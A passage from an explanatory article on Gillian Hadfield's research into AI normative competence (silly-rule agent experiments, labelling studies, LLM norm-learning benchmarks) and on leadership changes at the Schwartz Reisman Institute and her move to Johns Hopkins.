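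- **Silly rule:** the poisonous berry and one harmless berry were both forbidden.

Agents learned to avoid the poison under either set of rules but not without rules, because punishment came much sooner than the poison's effects. After the initial learning, groups with rules also earned more in total than groups without, even counting the losses from punishment.

Köster and colleagues trained 15 populations under each set of rules and compared their earnings over ten periods of training. More surprisingly, groups with the extra silly rule earned significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods, and the differences in the fourth and fifth remained significant after a correction for making ten comparisons. The gap in the fourth period works out at about 1.4 standard deviations, which is large. The advantage was temporary, so the silly rule helped groups learn faster but did not make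 them permanently richer.

Köster and colleagues attribute this to practice at punishing. Agents have to learn which berries to avoid one by one, but they punish violations of every rule in the same way. With two forbidden berries, they had more offenders to practise on, so they became good at punishing earlier, and others then learned to avoid the poisonous berry earlier.

An apparently wasteful rule can make up for the points the group loses by enforcing it. Each time an agent punishes another for eating the harmless berry, the offender loses 35 points and the punisher gains 15, so the group loses 20. A poisoned agent loses 3 points on every later berry, or 60 points if it eats 20 of them. If the extra practice prevents one such poisoning, it offsets the group's loss from three punishments.

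To check the explanation, the researchers put single agents in an empty room with one object. Agents trained with the silly rule were quicker to punish an offender and more reluctant to approach the poisonous berry. Under the important rule, populations that punished more in early training tended to spend less time poisoned later (a correlation of −0.79). The correlation under the silly rule was weaker (−0.39) and not statistically significant.

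The experiment shows that silly rules can help a group learn, but Köster and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't establish why human societies have them. They chose which berries were forbidden and built in a generous reward for punishing offenders, so the simulation doesn't explain how such rules or rewards would arise among people. The group was also far smaller than a human society, with only twelve agents. The results are even weaker evidence about AI products, because these agents were small networks trained only to gather berries. They learned to punish whatever the experimenters had marked, and would presumably have enforced a harmful rule just as readily.

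### Judging facts and judging norms

In the berry world, a change of colour shows beyond doubt that someone has broken a rule. In real life, people often disagree about whether someone has broken a rule, and companies increasingly use AI to decide such cases, for example when they moderate online comments. One way to train the AI is to ask people only factual questions, such as whether a comment contains obscene language, and let software apply the rule. In *Judging facts, judging norms* (Science Advances, 2023), Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues showed that this produces harsher judgments than people would make. Hadfield and Hadfield-Menell were among the six authors, whose affiliations included MIT, the University of Toronto and Vector.

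The researchers invented four rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for an apartment building and guidelines for an online forum. Each prohibited three features. A school meal, for instance, broke the policy if it was high in sugar, contained a lot of fried food or had less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables. For each rule, they collected 2,000 images or comments in which at least one prohibited feature was arguably present. They recruited 3,373 people in the United States and Canada through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

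Twenty people saw each item without the rule and said which features were present. If someone ticked any feature, the researchers counted that as a violation. Another 20 people read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then gave their reasons. Logically the two methods should agree, but the first, in which people recorded only facts, produced a higher count of violations. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets.

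If 12 of 20 people tick at least one prohibited feature for a meal, its violation score is 60 per cent. With a gap of 15 to 20 points, only eight or nine of the 20 people who see the rule (40 to 45 per cent) would say that the meal breaks it. Software that follows the majority would ban the meal based on the first set of answers and allow it based on the second.

Balagopalan and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. The gap remained when they told the people recording facts the setting, such as an office or school. In smaller checks, asking about "compliance" rather than "violation" made no significant difference, and neither did the order in which people gave the verdict and the facts. The researchers favour the interpretation that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm someone. This is plausible, but the experiment did not measure what the labellers thought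 was at stake.

The researchers then trained image and text classifiers on each set of answers and tested them against the verdicts of people who had seen the rule. Models trained on facts were less accurate and more often reported violations where people saw none, because their training data contained more violations. The loss in accuracy was as large as that from randomly corrupting 20 to 40 per cent of the labels, or from discarding 50 to 95 per cent of the data. For the forum comments, training on people's verdicts improved accuracy by 5.5 per cent, compared with 2.1 per cent from switching to a larger model.

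These are big effects for a change in how one asks a question, but they come from invented rules, deliberately ambiguous examples and classifiers much smaller than today's language models. Balagopalan and colleagues suspected that companies routinely train on factual labels, but found few public examples. It is also debatable whether the lenient verdict is right. Someone accused of breaking a rule may want the benefit of the doubt, while someone who relies on the rule may prefer a system that applies it exactly as written.

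### Normative competence since 2025

The field has moved on quickly since both studies, but Hadfield has kept to their basic idea. In 2026 the Knight First Amendment Institute published *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, which she wrote with Hadfield-Menell and Rakshit Trivedi. It is a research agenda for "normative competence", which they define as a system's ability to detect social sanctions, work out which behaviour caused them, and adjust what it does next. They want systems to do this on the spot instead of relying only on values learned in training. They also call for institutions that would settle unclear cases for AI systems, much as courts and councils do for people.

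The Schwartz Reisman Institute supported this research. It advertised postdoctoral positions in a programme on human norms headed by Hadfield, and its first Absolutely Interdisciplinary conference, held in 2021 on human and machine normativity, drew more than 270 participants, according to the institute's *What's Happening*. The conference was a direct attempt to meet the institute's field-building objective. Joel Leibo of DeepMind, who co-wrote the berry study, later spoke at the conference with William Cunningham, a faculty fellow at the institute. Hadfield's curriculum vitae lists a continuing project with Cunningham on why people copy others, and a 2026 article with Atrisha Sarkar, a former postdoctoral fellow at the institute, on how recommender systems distort the expression of public opinion.

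The experiments now use language models and are mainly run at Hadfield's new laboratory at Johns Hopkins. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) put a small language model into a group of others that were answering difficult exam questions. Satija was at Vector and the other five authors, including Hadfield, were at Johns Hopkins. The group followed a silly norm, such as replacing the word "because" with "brimble", and a newcomer that broke it received only the reply "No response." A newcomer with just a memory of earlier rounds largely failed to learn the norm. Extra software for working out norms helped a lot, but it also copied other agents' personal habits, which nobody enforced, even when copying them hurt performance. With a 200-word limit and habits such as opening with a sonnet, performance on both the questions and the norm fell by more than half, even with the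 strongest model tested in that role. Young children, by contrast, copy fewer pointless actions when copying puts them at a disadvantage.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, a Johns Hopkins study that Hadfield co-supervised, tested stronger models in simulated places such as a café. The newcomer has 200 steps to learn one of 50 arbitrary norms, such as queueing in a zigzag, while a red X briefly marks anyone who breaks it. It must then complete new tasks without a single violation:

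| Newcomer | Tasks completed with no violation |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0% |

The two results for GPT-5.6 Sol are the most informative, since they show that the model can usually follow a norm but has trouble finding out what it is. The human figure combines the best performance on each of 25 norms, so it shows that the tasks can be solved, not how well a typical person would do. Models learned mostly from their own punishments. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents had to keep their distance from members of another group, and held to this while others broke the supposed rule 173 times without punishment. It dropped the rule only when it was punished itself.

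The two studies partly disagree. When Li and colleagues gave every other agent a meaningless habit, GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook the habit for the norm, at least for the eight norms it had already mastered. The results may differ because a red X appears right after the forbidden move, while a refusal to reply, like much real disapproval, doesn't show which part of a long answer was wrong.

Hadfield is an author of both studies, so neither is an independent test of the idea. They show that the ability she called for in 2018 is still missing or unreliable. This supports working on it but does not show that her approach will succeed. Training a small model on some of the NormGym norms raised its success rate on other norms from zero to only 13.7 per cent.

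Other work raises problems that these tests leave out. *NormGym* uses one fixed norm at a time. *Norm mining, identification, and detection*, a 2026 review of the field, lists changing norms and subgroups with different rules among the main open challenges. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) adopts the goal of normatively competent agents but criticizes multi-agent reinforcement learning, the method used in the berry study, arguing that agents trained this way cannot recognize existing norms or understand their deeper purpose. It suggests adding contractualist reasoning, in which a system considers what rules the people affected could agree on.

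Another question is whether machines should follow the norms they find. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that robots trained on texts such as old children's stories may help outdated norms persist. A system that learns from how people react today would avoid some of this problem. But Hadfield and her co-authors want AI systems to help enforce norms, and if many machines enforced today's norms, those norms could become harder to change.

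Hadfield told Patel that morality is a scheme people coordinate on to classify behaviour, and that what matters is whether most people in a society find its reasoning fair. This explains how norms stay stable, but it is less help to a minority that the majority treats badly, because an AI system could learn that society's norms very well and still have no reason to refuse to follow them.

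## The handover of 2023–24 and the move to Johns Hopkins

Hadfield left the directorship at the end of December 2023, six months before her appointment was due to end, and Kelly Lyons became interim director on January 1, 2024. Hadfield kept the Schwartz Reisman Chair until its five-year term ended in June. On June 3 she announced that she was moving to Johns Hopkins University, and she started there on July 1. A short biography that calls her the institute's director and chair "until 2024" obscures the earlier end of her directorship.

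### The reasons given

Lyons, a professor in the University of Toronto's Faculty of Information, was already one of the institute's three associate directors. She had previously run a research centre at IBM's Toronto laboratory. When the institute announced her appointment, it gave no reason for Hadfield's decision to step down.

The closest thing to an explanation in the announcement is that Schmidt Futures, the philanthropy of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, had recently made Hadfield a senior fellow in AI2050, its programme for research on hard problems in AI. The institute mentioned the fellowship alongside the news that she would stay on as chair, and Hadfield said she would keep contributing through her research on AI regulation. A reasonable guess is that she wanted more time for that research, but neither she nor the institute said so. The fellowship also does not seem to rule out a senior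 role at the institute, since Roger Grosse, one of the next chairs, and Sheila McIlraith, an associate director, have both held it alongside their posts.

According to Schmidt Sciences' *Gillian Hadfield*, Hadfield's AI2050 project aims to work out how to build normatively competent AI, and then to "ensure that this is how AI systems are in fact built". The first aim continues her existing research on norms, but the second is much harder for a professor to achieve because it depends on what a few large companies decide.

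Hadfield stayed active in Toronto that spring. She spoke about regulatory markets at the institute's April workshop, and *Science* published two papers she had co-written on governing advanced AI, one of them with many co-authors, including McIlraith and Geoffrey Hinton. Most of the work on those papers must have come before the handover, so they are little evidence of how she used the time it freed.

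Her reason for going to Johns Hopkins is clearer, though she explained it only briefly. Hadfield (2024) called it "an amazing opportunity to amplify my work on AI policy and alignment" and did not criticize Toronto. The university said only that her term as chair was ending. It did not mention Johns Hopkins when it announced her successors, or say whether it had offered her a second term. Five months earlier, the institute had expected her to keep playing "an essential role" in its research, so either her plans changed during the spring or she had not yet made them public.

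### Three successors

On July 1, 2024, David Lie, a computer security engineer and one of the original research leads, began a four-year term as director. The university also split the single chair into two and gave them to Grosse and David Duvenaud for five years each, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Lie appointed Director of SRI* (2024). Both are machine learning researchers who work on AI safety, and both were founding members of the Vector Institute. Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, had held both the directorship and the original chair.

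Lie set a narrower goal than the 2021 plan, which had aimed for AI that benefits all of humanity. He said a top priority was to make the institute and the university the main places in Canada, "and perhaps in the world", for AI safety discussion and research. In the University of Toronto's *AI safety, cybersecurity experts take on key roles at Schwartz Reisman Institute*, he argued that security researchers can make a particular contribution because they are used to systems that behave in ways nobody planned for.

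The handover changed the kind of expert in charge more than it changed the institute's interest in safety. The institute already had a monthly AI safety discussion group in 2021, and it credited McIlraith with helping to steer it towards the subject before Lie took over. Hadfield also described much of her own work as alignment.

Grosse and Duvenaud were both working at Anthropic, the AI company Jack Clark co-founded, when Toronto appointed them. Duvenaud was designing tests for catastrophic misalignment in future models and ways to reduce the danger, and Grosse had helped develop a safety tool. By 2026 Duvenaud had finished what the institute calls an extended sabbatical at Anthropic, while Grosse was still on its technical staff, studying how particular training data affect a model. Hadfield had been an adviser to OpenAI, so Grosse has the closer tie to an AI company, at least by title.

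The university disclosed these ties in its announcement. There is a good case for them, since much safety research needs access to the most advanced models. Grosse also argued that academics can take on fundamental questions that are not on a company's "critical path". But Duvenaud wants the institute to be credible when governments ask for help with AI policy. Those governments will be deciding how to regulate Anthropic, among other companies, and they should know that one of the institute's two chairs works there.

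Lie was still director in 2026. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Who We Are* lists him alongside Duvenaud, Grosse, McIlraith, the executive director Monique Crichlow, and Hinton as strategic advisor. All except Crichlow are computer scientists or engineers. Lie has a cross-appointment in law and has worked for years on privacy and data sharing with the legal scholar Lisa Austin, who was due to return as an associate director for 2024–25 but is no longer listed. The leadership now looks closer to Hinton's early hope for the institute, that deep learning would disrupt the humanities, than to Hadfield's.

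The eight research leads for 2025–26 were a more varied group, with three computer scientists and one lead each from law, philosophy, psychology, English, and science and technology studies. The psychologist Michael Inzlicht and the literary scholar Avery Slater were new that year, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Eight research leads drive SRI's mission forward with new projects*. Economics and political science had leads in earlier years but none in 2025–26.

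### The plan for 2025–28

The new strategic plan's three themes are safe AI systems, data integrity, and the social impacts of technology. The table compares the institute's published summary of the new plan with the plan from Hadfield's directorship.

| In the 2021–24 plan | In the summary of the 2025–28 plan |
|---|---|
| Interdisciplinarity | Kept as a priority |
| Field-building | Not mentioned |
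| Regulatory innovation, including regulatory markets | "Real-world policy impact" and leadership in AI governance, with no mention of regulatory markets |
| AI for social good | Not mentioned by name, though social impacts are a theme |
| Expansion into biotechnology after five years | Not mentioned |
| Responsible AI and better data rules, within two broad questions | Safe AI and data integrity as separate themes |

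An item missing from a summary of a few sentences may still be in the plan. AI for social good, for example, remains on the research agenda in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Research Overview*, along with legal design and systems of governance. Some of the older wording is also almost unchanged. The 2021 plan called for "democratic, agile, and efficient governance", and the University of Toronto's *Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society (SRI)* now has "democratic, agile and effective governance".

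The loss of regulatory markets from the summary is easier to interpret, because the scheme was Hadfield's and she took it with her. The institute still does policy work, but of a more conventional kind. In 2026 it sent the Canadian government nine recommendations on AI transparency, drawing on 20 affiliated researchers, and Anna Su, the law professor among the research leads, began recruiting for a working group on AI and human rights. Field-building may also have continued under other names. Duvenaud co-organized a third workshop on what kind of stable society could follow artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. The workshop, which economists, political scientists and technologists attended, was arguably an attempt to start a new field.

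Hadfield's interest in norms has also had some influence on later research. McIlraith is developing ways for small and medium-sized businesses to make AI agents follow the rules of their sector and country, as well as social norms. Toryn Klassen, one of the project's postdoctoral researchers, was already at the institute in early 2024.

Funding for technical safety research has grown. Lie and 18 collaborators, five of them also from the institute, won $5.6 million over four years for work on robust, secure and safe AI, according to the University of Toronto's *SRI director David Lie and CS collaborators awarded $5.6 million*. The funders are Canada's science and engineering research council and the Communications Security Establishment, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency. The grant is ten times the size of the two Rockefeller Foundation grants for AI governance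 in 2020 and 2021 combined. The comparison is imperfect because most of the 19 researchers are outside the institute and technical work usually costs more than workshops. Still, it suggests that a director with Lie's background can raise money from sources that Hadfield probably could not.

### The post at Johns Hopkins

Hadfield joined Johns Hopkins in both the School of Government and Policy in Washington, which was new when she arrived, and the engineering school's computer science department. Her first titles were professor of government and policy and research professor in computer science. In June 2025, according to the online encyclopedia entry *Gillian Hadfield*, the university announced on its news site that she had become Bloomberg Distinguished Professor of AI Alignment and Governance. Johns Hopkins created these professorships, funded by Michael Bloomberg, for scholars who work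 across its schools.

Hadfield's job at Johns Hopkins is closer to her research than the directorship was. In Toronto she ran an institute that mostly supported other people's projects. She now leads the Normativity Lab, a group of computer scientists, cognitive scientists and legal scholars, and teaches a course on AI safety, alignment and governance. Her CV lists no administrative post at Johns Hopkins.

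Several current projects follow directly from the laboratory's experiments on language models. Hadfield lists a benchmark to test whether language models can cope with norms that change over time and differ between groups, which the earlier tests left out, and another to measure legal reasoning. In a third project, she, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Rakshit Trivedi and Konstantinos Mitsopoulos are giving simulated agents a court-like institution that classifies behaviour as acceptable or not, which the berry-gathering agents lacked.

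Hadfield has also continued to bring disciplines together. She convened a workshop on AI and evolutionary theory at Arizona State University in October 2025. According to her *Bio*, she directed a three-week programme in Washington for the AGI Governance Fellows in 2026. She co-directed it with the philosopher Seth Lazar, who is also a professor at the School of Government and Policy, and Nick Caputo, an AI governance researcher.

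Hadfield mainly worries that governments are too slow for AI. In *Navigating the AGI Reckoning*, a presentation of his own laboratory's work, Lazar assumes that liberal democracies are already sliding into crises that worsen one another. He thinks AI-enabled authoritarianism might dominate the world by the end of the 2030s, though AI may also be the best hope of escape. The two views are compatible but lead to different priorities, because someone who expects institutions to fail soon has less reason to spend years designing a licensing system that relies on them.

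Washington is a sensible place from which to promote such a system. Hadfield says in her biography that the proposed Great American AI Act includes elements of her work with Clark on regulatory markets. She does not identify them, and the act is only a proposal, so this is weaker evidence of influence than a pilot would be. Any influence is also hard to credit to the move, since she and Clark first published the idea while she was in Toronto.

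Her role at OpenAI ended in 2023, and she is now a part-time visiting researcher at Google, another company that a regulatory market would cover. She works on cooperation among AI agents in Google's Paradigms of Intelligence group.

### What remains in Toronto

Hadfield is still a faculty affiliate of the Schwartz Reisman Institute, a faculty member of the Vector Institute, and a "status-only" professor of law at the University of Toronto, an unpaid title for people whose main job is elsewhere. Her CIFAR chair at Vector ended in 2025. The parting seems to have been friendly. In 2024 the university gave her two awards for the impact of her work, one for its effect on public policy.

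It is less clear when she stopped being a regular professor at Toronto. Her Schmidt Sciences biography describes her as "on leave" from her professorships in law and strategic management, but her CV of June 2026 lists both as ending in 2024. The biography is probably older, because it gives her original Johns Hopkins titles and lists the CIFAR chair as current. She may therefore have gone on leave in July 2024 and resigned later, with the CV showing the year she stopped working at Toronto. The CV is the better guide to her present position, but it doesn't establish when the leave ended.
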